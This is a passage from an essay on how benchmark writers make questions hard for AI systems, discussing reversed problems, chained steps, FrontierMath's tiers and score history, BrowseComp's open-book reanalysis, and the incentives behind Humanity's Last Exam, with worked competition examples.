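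One of their examples starts with finding the shortest path through a network. The reversed version asks for a network with N points and M links in which the shortest path from the first point to the last has length L, and the shortest set of links that connects every point has total length W. Many networks may qualify, so the question needs a checker. No such network exists if L is greater than W, because the set of links that connects every point contains a path from the first point to the last that is no longer than W.

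Another example is quicksort, a standard method that sorts a list by repeatedly picking one item and splitting the others into smaller and larger ones. The reversed version asks for a list that makes quicksort as slow as possible when it always picks the first item. A list that is already in order does this, because each split leaves one side empty and removes only one item. Most algorithms textbooks explain this answer, though the question sounds harder than sorting a list.

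Peng and colleagues also found that questions become less reliable as they get harder. Three experts with doctorates examined 200 questions from the system and judged 82 per cent of the accepted ones to be sound. About 10 per cent of the rejected ones were sound too, including some that the AI verifier had labelled unsolvable because they were too hard for it. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox", and the same problem limits ReverseMath.

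Even when the answer is unique and the text doesn't give it away, the solver may not need to work backward. The seating problem could hide the 7 instead of the 3 and ask how many people are at the table if there are 144 seatings. The solver can still use the original method, trying one table size after another. Six people give 12 seatings, seven give 144 and eight give 1,440, so this takes only a few tries.

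### How experienced composers work

People who write competition problems also start from something they know, but they choose it far more carefully than a program that masks numbers at random. For *Feeling of innovation in expert problem posing*, Kontorovich and Koichu (2012) recorded more than ten hours of meetings with a composer they call Leo, who coached Israel's olympiad team. Leo kept a stock of more than forty "nesting ideas", the researchers' term for ideas that each tie together a family of problems, and described over twenty problems that came from altering one of them.

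In one case Leo needed an algebra problem for a competition for 13- to 15-year-olds. A well-known trick simplifies fractions with square roots in the denominator, but Leo thought it boring because everybody knew it, and so moved to cube roots. The resulting problem asks students to simplify

1/(∛4 + ∛6 + ∛9) + 1/(∛9 + ∛12 + ∛16) + 1/(∛16 + ∛20 + ∛25)

The solution uses the identity a³ − b³ = (a − b)(a² + ab + b²). If a is ∛3 and b is ∛2, the left side is 1 and the second factor on the right is the first denominator, so the first fraction equals ∛3 − ∛2. In the same way, the other two equal ∛4 − ∛3 and ∛5 − ∛4. When the three are added, the ∛3 and ∛4 terms cancel, and the sum is ∛5 − ∛2.

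Anyone can break ∛5 − ∛2 into three steps and disguise each step as a fraction. The student sees only the fractions and has to reverse the process. Leo knew the route before he wrote the question, and nothing in Kontorovich and Koichu's account suggests that he ever had to find it from the fractions alone.

Leo judged each new problem by how much it differed from problems he already knew, which is not the same as difficulty. He said that rewording problems from the internet would fill a competition paper in under half an hour but would do nobody any good. Some of the differences were small, as when he changed the classic question of when a clock's hands coincide into one about when they are perpendicular.

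Other composers also seem to want more than difficulty. Kontorovich later studied 26 of them in nine countries, in *Problem-posing triggers or where do mathematics competition problems come from?*, and found that some problems began when a composer noticed a mathematical phenomenon and extracted it. *Creation of problems for mathematical competitions* lists the four goals these composers shared: teaching meaningful mathematics, making students like the subject, challenging them and surprising them. A composer with these goals would reject many inversions that a benchmark writer might accept, including most of the long integrals above.

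### Open problems and stated targets

Benchmark writers who want harder material than this may turn to research, where working backward from a known result is arguably little use. Suppose, for example, that n students and n employers each rank the other side. A way of pairing them all up is stable if no student and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Mathematicians don't know the maximum number of stable pairings that a single set of rankings can allow. As of 2025, the best known examples had about 2.28ⁿ, and mathematicians had proved that the number could not exceed about 3.55ⁿ.

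Nobody can write an answer key for the maximum, because its exact value is unknown. If the question asks for the best possible example, somebody may find one better than the key, and a grading program would mark it wrong. A question that asks for a proof lowering the upper bound of 3.55ⁿ has no short answer, because such proofs can take many forms. A program could check an example that reaches 2.28ⁿ, but somebody has already found one, and solvers who are given that target know that it is reachable and when to stop. According to this argument, whenever there is a gap between the known bounds, only the easiest part of the problem can become a closed-ended question.

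The argument is right about the answer key, but a stated target doesn't always make a question easy. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 126 competition problems that ask for an object, such as a grid or a colouring, and includes a checker for each. In one, from the 2022 IMO, the solver fills an n × n grid with the numbers from 1 to n² and must find the smallest possible number of uphill paths. An uphill path starts on a cell that is smaller than all its neighbours and always steps to a larger neighbour. A starting cell alone also counts as a path.

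The answer is 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is 25 for a 4 × 4 grid. Showing that there can't be fewer is fairly easy. The grid has 2n(n − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells, and for each pair at least one uphill path ends by stepping from the smaller cell to the larger. The path consisting of a starting cell alone adds one more. It is difficult to find a grid with no other paths. Filling the 4 × 4 grid row by row from 1 to 16 gives 69 paths. A grid with the rows 1 2 3 16, 9 15 4 5, 10 11 14 6 and 12 13 8 7 gives exactly 25.

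Another test set, Omni-MATH, includes this problem and accepts the formula for the number of paths as the answer. Balunović and colleagues state the number and ask for the grid, which they consider significantly harder. Stating the number helps little because a solver might guess the formula from small cases.

The stable-pairings problem differs in that its best known examples are already in the literature, so a solver may only have to remember them. The hard part is beating them. A question that asks for a better example needs a way to check answers but no answer key, though its author can't be sure that a better example exists.

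To keep their problems hard, Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 competition problems and picked 158, looking for those where the construction makes up most of the official solution and the number of possible objects is large. They later dropped 32. They also had AI agents try to solve the problems by brute force, and revised those that were too easy to solve this way. On the final set, agents that only searched solved at most 8 per cent. An agent that searched small cases and generalised from them solved 16.7 per cent, and the researchers kept those problems because spotting the pattern takes some reasoning.

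In early 2025 the best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 53.8 per cent. It solved every tested variation, such as grids of different sizes, for only 34.9 per cent of the problems. Those models are now out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do today. They do show that these problems were still hard for the systems of the time, even with a checkable target.

### When the reverse direction is harder

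The seating problem with the 7 hidden is only a reversed exercise. Anyone who could solve the original can solve it by repeating the same calculation for each possible starting point. This works whenever there are few starting points and each is quick to test. A question that asks for an object from a huge collection can't be solved this way, because there are too many possibilities to test. There are about 21 trillion ways to put the numbers 1 to 16 in a 4 × 4 grid, and no computer could try every way to put the numbers 1 to 100 in a 10 × 10 grid.

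A question with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy if there is a known method for finding a correct one. A list of a thousand items has far more orderings than any grid above has fillings, but the quicksort question is still easy. The same is true of a problem in MathConstruct that asks for a 10 × 10 table of numbers with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and every row a combination of the same three rows. It looks hard until one thinks of putting (i − j)² in row i and column j. This equals i² − 2ij + j², so each row is a combination of a row of ones, the row 1, 2, 3, ... and the row of squares.

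Inversion adds genuine difficulty when the writer's forward step removes the signs of the route and the solver has no routine for recovering it. The simplified integral meets both conditions for students working by hand, and Leo's fractions meet them for a teenager who knows the identity but has no reason to think of it. A textbook wouldn't help that teenager much, because it would only supply the identity. Another of Leo's problems, which asks for a proof that two ellipses with a common focus cross at no more than two points, is a doubtful case. It becomes much easier with an uncommon definition of the ellipse. Leo said that ellipses make good problems partly because few people know their properties, and to that extent the difficulty comes from obscure knowledge.

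A writer can test whether reversing a question makes it harder by giving the original question to some solvers and the reversed version to others of similar ability. If both groups do equally well, the reversal has not made the question harder. The result will hold only until solvers learn the trick. Leo turned to cube roots because competitors had already learned the trick with square roots, and they can learn the new one as soon as a coach puts it on a training sheet.

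## Does chaining several results into one question make it harder, or only longer?

An author who has several modest results, none of them hard to reverse, can join them into one question. In composition, each step needs the answer to the step before, and the solver reports only the last answer. Two problems from the previous section make a small chain. In the first, seven people sit around a table, no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may sit together, and the solver counts the possible seatings, s. In the second, the solver finds the smallest possible number of uphill paths in a grid with s rows and s columns, filled with the numbers from 1 to s². There are 144 seatings, so the answer is 2 × 144 × 143 + 1 = 41,185.

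Neither half has become harder, and anyone who can solve the two problems separately can solve the chain. But a mistake in the first half now makes the final answer wrong. Someone who counts rotations of the same seating as different gets 1,008 seatings instead of 144, and then a final answer of 2,030,113, which looks as plausible as the right one. If the grid had √s rows instead, the solver would have found that √1,008 isn't a whole number and gone back.

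### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a question has five steps and a solver gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten steps it is 35 per cent, and with twenty it is 12 per cent. An author can therefore lower the score as far as they like by adding steps, even if the solver finds none of them difficult.

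A chain becomes easier if the solver can tell when a step has gone wrong. With up to three tries at each step, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens one time in a thousand. A chain of five steps then succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, and a chain of twenty succeeds 98 per cent of the time. So a long chain of manageable steps is hard only if errors go unnoticed. A solver with a computer can notice many of them by testing a formula on small cases or doing a calculation a second way.

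Retrying helps only if the failures are bad luck. A solver who doesn't know the theorem needed for the fourth step will fail there every time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results of running OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same FrontierMath problems 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of them in a single run. If every problem had had the same 29 per cent chance in every run, GPT-5 would have solved practically all of them at least once in 32 runs, but it solved only 46 per cent. The researchers then gave it another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

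That still doesn't prove that GPT-5 lacked an idea. A footnote to the same article describes a problem with ten steps and an even chance of getting each one right. A run succeeds one time in 1,024, so it takes about 709 runs to have an even chance of one success. If all ten of the retried problems had been like that, the extra 1,000 runs would still have produced nothing 38 per cent of the time. From the scores alone, a very long question and one that needs a missing idea can look the same. A solver who could check each step would soon tell them apart, because the ten-step problem would then take only about twenty attempts at individual steps.

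### How FrontierMath builds its questions

Much of the evidence on long questions with short answers comes from FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the rules that more than 60 mathematicians followed in writing the problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as an exact whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who skipped the mathematics should have less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing the answer, so many of the answers are very large numbers.

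Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity, difficulty and possible shortcuts. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 had an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a later audit put the error rate at 42 per cent.

The original 300 FrontierMath problems came in three tiers. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. In July 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field, then compressed the result into one question that a program could grade. A Tier 4 problem therefore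 chains together the stages of a research project, without showing the solver the intermediate steps.

Evan Chen, one of the IMO's coordinators, compared these problems with olympiad problems in a blog post, *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024). An olympiad problem should need a new idea, little calculation and no specialised knowledge. A FrontierMath problem should also need a new idea, but with a lot of calculation and specialised knowledge, since an AI system can run programs and look things up. Chen thinks this also allows FrontierMath to use short answers. A short answer to an olympiad problem is usually easy to guess and hard to prove, so somebody has to grade the proof. FrontierMath can ask the solver to design an algorithm and run it, as programming contests do, and the output is hard to get in any other way.

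Allowing long calculations has a drawback, because machines are good at them. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* includes an example from a 2025 American competition. Rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 anticlockwise by 60° about the origin, and find where the old and new curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. AI models worked out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted the first equation into it, and solved

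3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A person may notice that the parabola is symmetrical, so rotating it gives the same curve as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The reflection doesn't move points on that line, so the parabola meets its image wherever it crosses the line. The crossing points satisfy x² + √3x − 4 = 0, and the positive root is x = (√19 − √3)/2. The models' method is longer but doesn't require noticing the symmetry. A contestant working by hand might run out of time, but the leading models of 2025 solved the problem reliably.

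### Thirteen pages and one number

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, described writing a Tier 4 problem in an interview with Research in Poland (2025). The problem had to be completely new, with no solution online, and its answer had to be a very large number so that a model couldn't guess it. He said he put all the expert knowledge from his years of study and work into the problem, which he called "my buried scientific work". The written solution is 13 dense pages. He thought even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to devise an approach.

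In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki later divided that solution into seven steps and recorded how far one AI model got in eleven separate attempts. The model was probably OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* mentions that GPT-5.4 solved his problem once in ten extra runs. Naskręcki wrote the analysis with an AI coding assistant, and some of the scores don't add up. For example, Run 4 is credited with two full steps and four half steps but has a score of 3 instead of 4. The counts below come from the analysis's step-by-step record, so they are rough.

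| Step | Found in full | Found in part | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure inside the problem | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number for the objects in question | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive a set of auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Decide which cases meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
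| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Only one of the eleven runs got the right answer. If the seven steps were independent, like the steps in the 59 per cent example, the chance of a run finding them all would be the product of the shares in the "found in full" column, about 1 in 93,000. Even one success in eleven runs would then be extremely unlikely. It seems much more likely that the steps are linked, so that a run that identifies the structure correctly also finds most of the remaining steps. Naskręcki considers step 7 the bottleneck, but only the successful run found step 3, step 5 or step 7 in full, so the data fit any of the three equally well.

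The model could not run its program at the size the question required, so it could not check its final answer. In the successful run, it called its result "our best guess". Taking the most common answer across runs wouldn't have helped either, because two runs answered zero and only one was right.

Three other runs estimated the answer from small cases, and all three were between 6.4 and 6.8 per cent too high. An error of that size would disappear in rounding if the true answer were 5, but it would be more than 60 million if the answer were a billion, so the rule about large answers kept these estimates from passing as correct.

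### Knowing every field at once

Naskręcki also said he didn't think any mathematician in the world could solve all 50 Tier 4 problems. He is very likely right, though the same is true of any test that pools questions from enough specialists. The software research company Galois expressed the same doubt about Tiers 2 and 3 in *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*, but added that no single problem requires superhuman ability.

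Chaining can combine several fields in a single question. Suppose each of five steps comes from a different field, and a specialist gets 95 per cent of steps right in their own field and 20 per cent elsewhere. The specialist's chance of getting the whole chain right is 0.95 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.15 per cent. An AI system that gets 80 per cent right in every field has a 33 per cent chance, although it is worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field. Five specialists working together, each doing the step from their own field, would have a 77 per cent chance. So five authors can write a question that none of them is likely to solve alone if each contributes one step.

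Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) reports a test of about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts at MIT. They formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours, with internet access, to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19 per cent of them, and o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 22 per cent. Between them, the eight teams solved 35 per cent, including every problem that o4-mini solved.

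The gap between 19 and 35 per cent is partly due to none of the eight teams having experts in all four specialised subjects, and partly due to luck, because the eight teams together had eight chances at each problem and the model had one. Epoch had picked problems that needed less background or matched the participants' own fields, so the model's wider knowledge would have helped it more on the full benchmark.

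### Thirty mathematicians in Berkeley

Epoch gathered the last problems for Tier 4 at a weekend meeting in Berkeley, California, in May 2025. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, thirty mathematicians split into groups of six and spent two days devising problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not. Each problem the model failed to solve earned its writer $7,500. The mathematicians had agreed to discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their e-mail and learned the questions.

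The payment rule was a model-failure filter, which keeps only questions that current AI models get wrong. It rejected a problem from Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia and one of the meeting's leaders. Ono described it as "a good Ph.D.-level problem" that experts would recognise as an open question. o4-mini spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version for practice, and had a correct answer within about ten minutes. Ono probably knew the answer already, since it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed it so quickly if the question was open. By the end of the weekend the group had ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

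The published accounts differ on how impressive this was. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* says o4-mini answered some of "the world's hardest solvable problems". Scientific American's version of the same article now says "the field's hardest". Both descriptions seem too strong. A month earlier, o4-mini had solved only around 20 per cent of the first three tiers, and in two days the mathematicians found ten problems it couldn't solve.

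Those ten problems were beyond one model in one particular month, but that doesn't make them hard. The mathematicians seem to have known this, because they were already discussing a "tier five" of questions that even the best of them couldn't solve.

### The right number by the wrong route

Large answers protect a question against lucky guesses and rough estimates, but not against a solver who works out the first few cases and guesses the rule. The chain of seatings and grids has this weakness. A program can try every way of filling grids with one, two and three rows, and will find that the smallest numbers of uphill paths are 1, 5 and 13, with gaps of 4 and 8. A solver who assumes the gaps continue as 12, 16, 20 and so on gets 41,185 paths for a grid with 144 rows, which is correct, and receives full credit without proving anything. Chen calls this "engineer's induction", and thought the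 organisers of FrontierMath were pretty ruthless about rejecting problems that seemed open to it.

Models nevertheless became good at chaining results. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* tested that Google model on a variant of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems. The intended route is to recognise a procedure in the question as stack-sorting, find or re-derive a formula that Defant published in 2020, and then do the calculation. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula itself, it succeeded only by computing small cases and extrapolating, so a guess replaced the step that needed the most thought.

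Reaching the right answer without correct reasoning is even easier when the answer is a small number. Epoch also gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 IMO about a snail that has to cross a grid with hidden monsters. The smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing is 3. Deep Think gave that answer in four of ten tries, each time with completely incorrect reasoning.

Some Tier 4 authors noticed shortcuts in models' solutions to their own problems. Early on, models solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics concerned with counting. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Pantone accepted both solutions as valid but said they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. 量子位 reports that when Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its problems, using assumptions that were correct but not properly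 justified.

GPT-5.4 Pro took a different kind of shortcut when it solved a problem that no model had solved before. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that contained much of the work the problem was meant to require. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

But models also solved Tier 4 problems in the way their authors had hoped. Jonathan Novak said Deep Think's approach to his problem was identical to his own. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a more challenging version, and the model solved that too. Epoch has quoted comments on only a handful of problems, too few to show how often models take shortcuts.

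A question can also be made harder by including a step where a plausible guess is wrong. One Tier 4 author, whose problem no model up to GPT-5.2 Pro had solved, thought the models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had run into the problem in his own research and learned that the truth was more subtle only when he was forced to attempt the proof. A false but tempting step catches solvers who skip the proof, which adding more ordinary steps would not do. Writing such a question probably also takes a better author, because someone has to make the mistake and recognize it before anyone can build a question around it.

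### From 2 per cent to saturation

When Epoch released FrontierMath, it tested six leading models and none solved more than 2 per cent. These are some of the scores since then, in per cent:

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2 | not yet written |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29 | 10 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31 |
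| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50 | 38 |
| Summer 2026, revised problems | Claude Fable 5 | | 90.2 |
| September 2026, revised problems | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6 |

Some of the rise came from letting models read and write more text per problem. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Greater reliability also contributed. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs in October 2025 and eight in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so each run missed two problems that the model solved in the other.

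OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of the problems and many of the solutions, but early results don't suggest that this access inflated its models' scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50 per cent of those that Epoch had held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 and 55 per cent respectively.

OpenAI's published figure of 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra equals 40 right answers out of 41. By 12 September 2026 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and 量子位 reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a benchmark results page, lists a run by Epoch on 29 September in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent.

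Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would solve the problems. Terence Tao thought the hardest of the original problems might remain unsolved for several years, and Epoch's website once warned that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. In an interview published on 11 September 2025, Naskręcki expected models to solve most of Tier 4 within two or three years. The news that the last problem had been solved came a year and a day later.

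The difficulty ratings did somewhat better than the forecasts, at least for a time. In October 2025 Deep Think solved about half of the Tier 1 problems and fewer in each higher tier. But Epoch found only weak correlations between the model's success and the finer ratings that authors had given each problem: −0.22 for the background knowledge needed, −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity, where −1 would mean that the rating predicted failure perfectly. Precision, the closest of the three to the length of a chain, accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in which problems the model solved.

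According to Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, question writers estimated creativity as a number of expert hours. This makes the creativity rating hard to interpret, because an expert may spend many hours on a problem either because it needs an idea or because it is long.

By the autumn of 2026 the order of the tiers may even have reversed. In an October review of AI forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd put the best score on FrontierMath at 94 per cent by September. If that figure refers to Tiers 1–3, the best score was six points higher on Tier 4, which Epoch built to be the hardest. This doesn't show that Tier 4 is easier, because it has only 41 private problems, the runs may have been of different models, and a few remaining errors in the much larger lower tiers would be enough to explain the gap. A mathematician would surely still find Tier 4 harder.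 But the tiers measure how much work a problem would be for a human expert, and they no longer predict which problems an AI system will get wrong.

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems, each of which, however long, had a solution that its author had already worked out. In the same month, Epoch was testing it on 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each model a budget of $300 per conjecture, and Astra settled two of them.

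## Is a question hard if its answer is buried in obscure sources?

An author can keep other people busy for days with a question built on one little-known fact rather than a theorem or a long chain of results. The question only has to describe the fact in words that a search engine can't match directly. BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI systems that browse the web, relies almost entirely on such facts. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from the same year, mixes them with problems that have to be worked out.

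### Narrowing a million novels to one

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers can take hours to find but minutes to check. Its first author, Jason Wei, also formulated the verifier's law, which describes this asymmetry. The question writers started with an answer, such as a person, an event or a research paper, and wrote a question that identifies it by its traits. Many other candidates share each trait, but only the answer has them all.

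Suppose there are a million novels in the world, and a question writer picks one that hardly anybody has read. It is set on an island (true of 1 novel in 20), is written in a language with fewer than five million speakers (1 in 100), and its author had worked as a vet (1 in 500). Separately, these traits fit 50,000, 10,000 and 2,000 novels. If they are independent, one novel in a million has all three, so the writer should expect about one match besides the chosen novel. The chance of at least one is 63 per cent, and a solver who found it would lose the point even though the answer fits all three traits. The writer therefore adds that the last chapter consists of letters, which is true of 1 novel in 100, and the chance of another match falls to about 1 per cent.

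Nobody can confirm that figure without going through a million novels, and real traits are rarely independent. For example, novelists who are vets may like islands more than other novelists do. The writer can therefore only roughly estimate whether the answer is unique.

A solver might start from the rarest trait. If a list of the 2,000 novels by vets exists, spending five minutes on each would take 167 hours and require little more than the ability to read. A program that needs five seconds per novel would finish in under three hours, and sixteen copies sharing the list would finish in about ten minutes. Someone writing a search question can't make the web bigger to prevent this, whereas someone writing a factoring problem can always choose longer primes and put the search out of reach of any number of computers.

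OpenAI also filtered out questions that its models could answer. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not answer the questions, with or without browsing, and that an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's system for long web searches, also failed. The questions cover entertainment, science, history, politics and geography.

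The filter did not hold for long. These are some of the scores since then, in per cent:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 49.7 |
| 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9 |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | 90.4 |
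| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, several agents | 92.2 |

The 2025 scores come from Wizwand's results page, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and those for Mythos 5 from R&D World (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents 92.2 per cent as a new record, but Mythos 5 had already scored slightly higher with several agents. For Mythos 5, the paper's table gives only the single-agent score of 88 per cent. In August, OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many AI models, varied the search service while keeping the model the same. Its best combination, Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching through Perplexity, scored 89.0 per cent. BrowseComp is therefore close to saturation about a year and a half after its release.

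### Handing over the documents

An author can use an open-book test to find out whether a question is hard or only obscure. Some solvers get the question alone, and others also get the sources its answer depends on. Human solvers need to be split into two groups of similar ability, but the same AI model can take both versions because it does not remember the first attempt.

Suppose solvers get 20 per cent right without the sources and 90 per cent with them. The question was then mostly obscure, because the sources removed most of the difficulty. If the score rises only from 20 to 25 per cent, the question was mostly hard, or its answer key is wrong. It helps to state the gain as a share of the points that solvers were missing:

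share recovered = (score with sources − score without) / (100 − score without)

This gives 88 per cent in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, ran such a test on BrowseComp. The original benchmark supplied only questions and answers, so the researchers first had to find supporting documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages supporting every clue. Then 14 university students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and marking the passages that supported each clue. When evidence was missing, the students had to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

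The researchers also wanted documents that would mislead a solver, so they had another model split each question into about seven simpler searches and collected the pages Google returned. The finished dataset has 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents each, and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Because every system searches the same collection, a difference in scores can't come from one company having better access to the web.

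Chen and colleagues then compared three conditions. In the first, the model used BM25, an older search method that looks for shared words. In the second it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer method that compares meanings. In the third, the researchers simply handed it all the supporting documents. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Word search | Meaning search | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
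| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |

When given the documents, GPT-4.1 recovered 92 per cent of the points it had missed with word search and 90 per cent of those it had missed with meaning search, even though it is not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Human annotators checked the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents contained what was needed. Qwen3-32B did a little worse, partly because the documents for 50 questions were too long for it to read. It answered about 89 per cent of the other questions correctly.

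So BrowseComp questions are almost entirely obscure, at least the 830 that Chen and colleagues kept. They dropped about a third of the original set. For 124 questions o3 gave no usable evidence, and for another 137 the researchers couldn't retrieve a page. The students rejected 175 more, most often because they couldn't find enough evidence even though they already had the answer. Those questions may be the most obscure, or their answers may be wrong, and we can't tell which from this test. The remaining questions were probably also easier to search for. GPT-5 scored 70.1 per cent on them with the better search method, against 54.9 per cent on the full benchmark using the open web.

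Supplying only the right documents also makes the question easier. A model given six relevant pages and no irrelevant ones might guess the name that keeps appearing. A stricter test would include some of the misleading pages, and the score would probably be below 93.5 per cent.

Choosing which source to give solvers is even harder in mathematics. A paper that states the answer would make any question seem hard only because its answer was hard to find, while a general textbook might not help at all. The fairest source is probably one that states the facts the question relies on and leaves the solver to apply them.

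### Seventy thousand attempts

Humanity's Last Exam is a more mixed case, because its organisers explicitly tried to exclude questions that a search could answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, at more than 500 institutions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which they and the contributors published in *Nature*, describes the procedure.

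The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The system tried each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.

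The system recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees first reviewed each question one to three times, then the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. This process narrowed the 13,000 questions to 6,000 and then to 2,500 public ones, with a further set kept private. Some of the 70,000 attempts may have been versions of the same question, because the organisers encouraged question writers to change details, such as the number of answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

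Questions had to be "non-searchable", but the rules also allowed questions on very specific knowledge, including precise historical details, trivia and local customs. One published example gives the inscription from a Roman tombstone in Palmyrene, the script of the ancient Syrian city of Palmyra, and asks for a translation. The stone is a well-known one from South Shields in northern England, so a solver who recognises it can look up a translation without knowing any Palmyrene. Another example describes a small bone embedded in a sheet of tendon near a hummingbird's tail, and asks how many pairs of tendons the bone supports. An ornithologist with the right anatomical description could answer it in minutes, but someone with neither the description nor a hummingbird to examine could not work out the answer by reasoning.

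A computer science example, by contrast, defines a process that keeps moving the two ends of an edge around a network. The solver must find the kinds of network for which every position becomes equally likely in the long run. The question states the whole process, so a student who has taken a probability course already has the facts and only has to work out the consequences.

### Jargon and prize money

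The collection procedure plausibly favoured questions like the first two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contributor has one free evening. They could write one excellent question, with a 20 per cent chance of winning $5,000, a 50 per cent chance of winning $500 and a 30 per cent chance of winning nothing. Or they could write five ordinary questions, each with a 40 per cent chance of winning $500. The excellent question is worth $1,250 on average and the five ordinary ones $1,000. But a contributor who wrote the five ordinary questions would win nothing only 8 per cent of the time, so a cautious person would write those.

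The review process makes this worse. Even someone in a neighbouring field needs a long time to judge whether a solution is routine or ingenious, and many hard problems look simple, whereas technical terms are easy to spot. A hurried reviewer may therefore accept an easy question full of jargon and reject a hard one in plain words. On this view, the mathematics questions, which make up 41 per cent of the exam, are at about the level of tests for students in the first two years of a doctorate.

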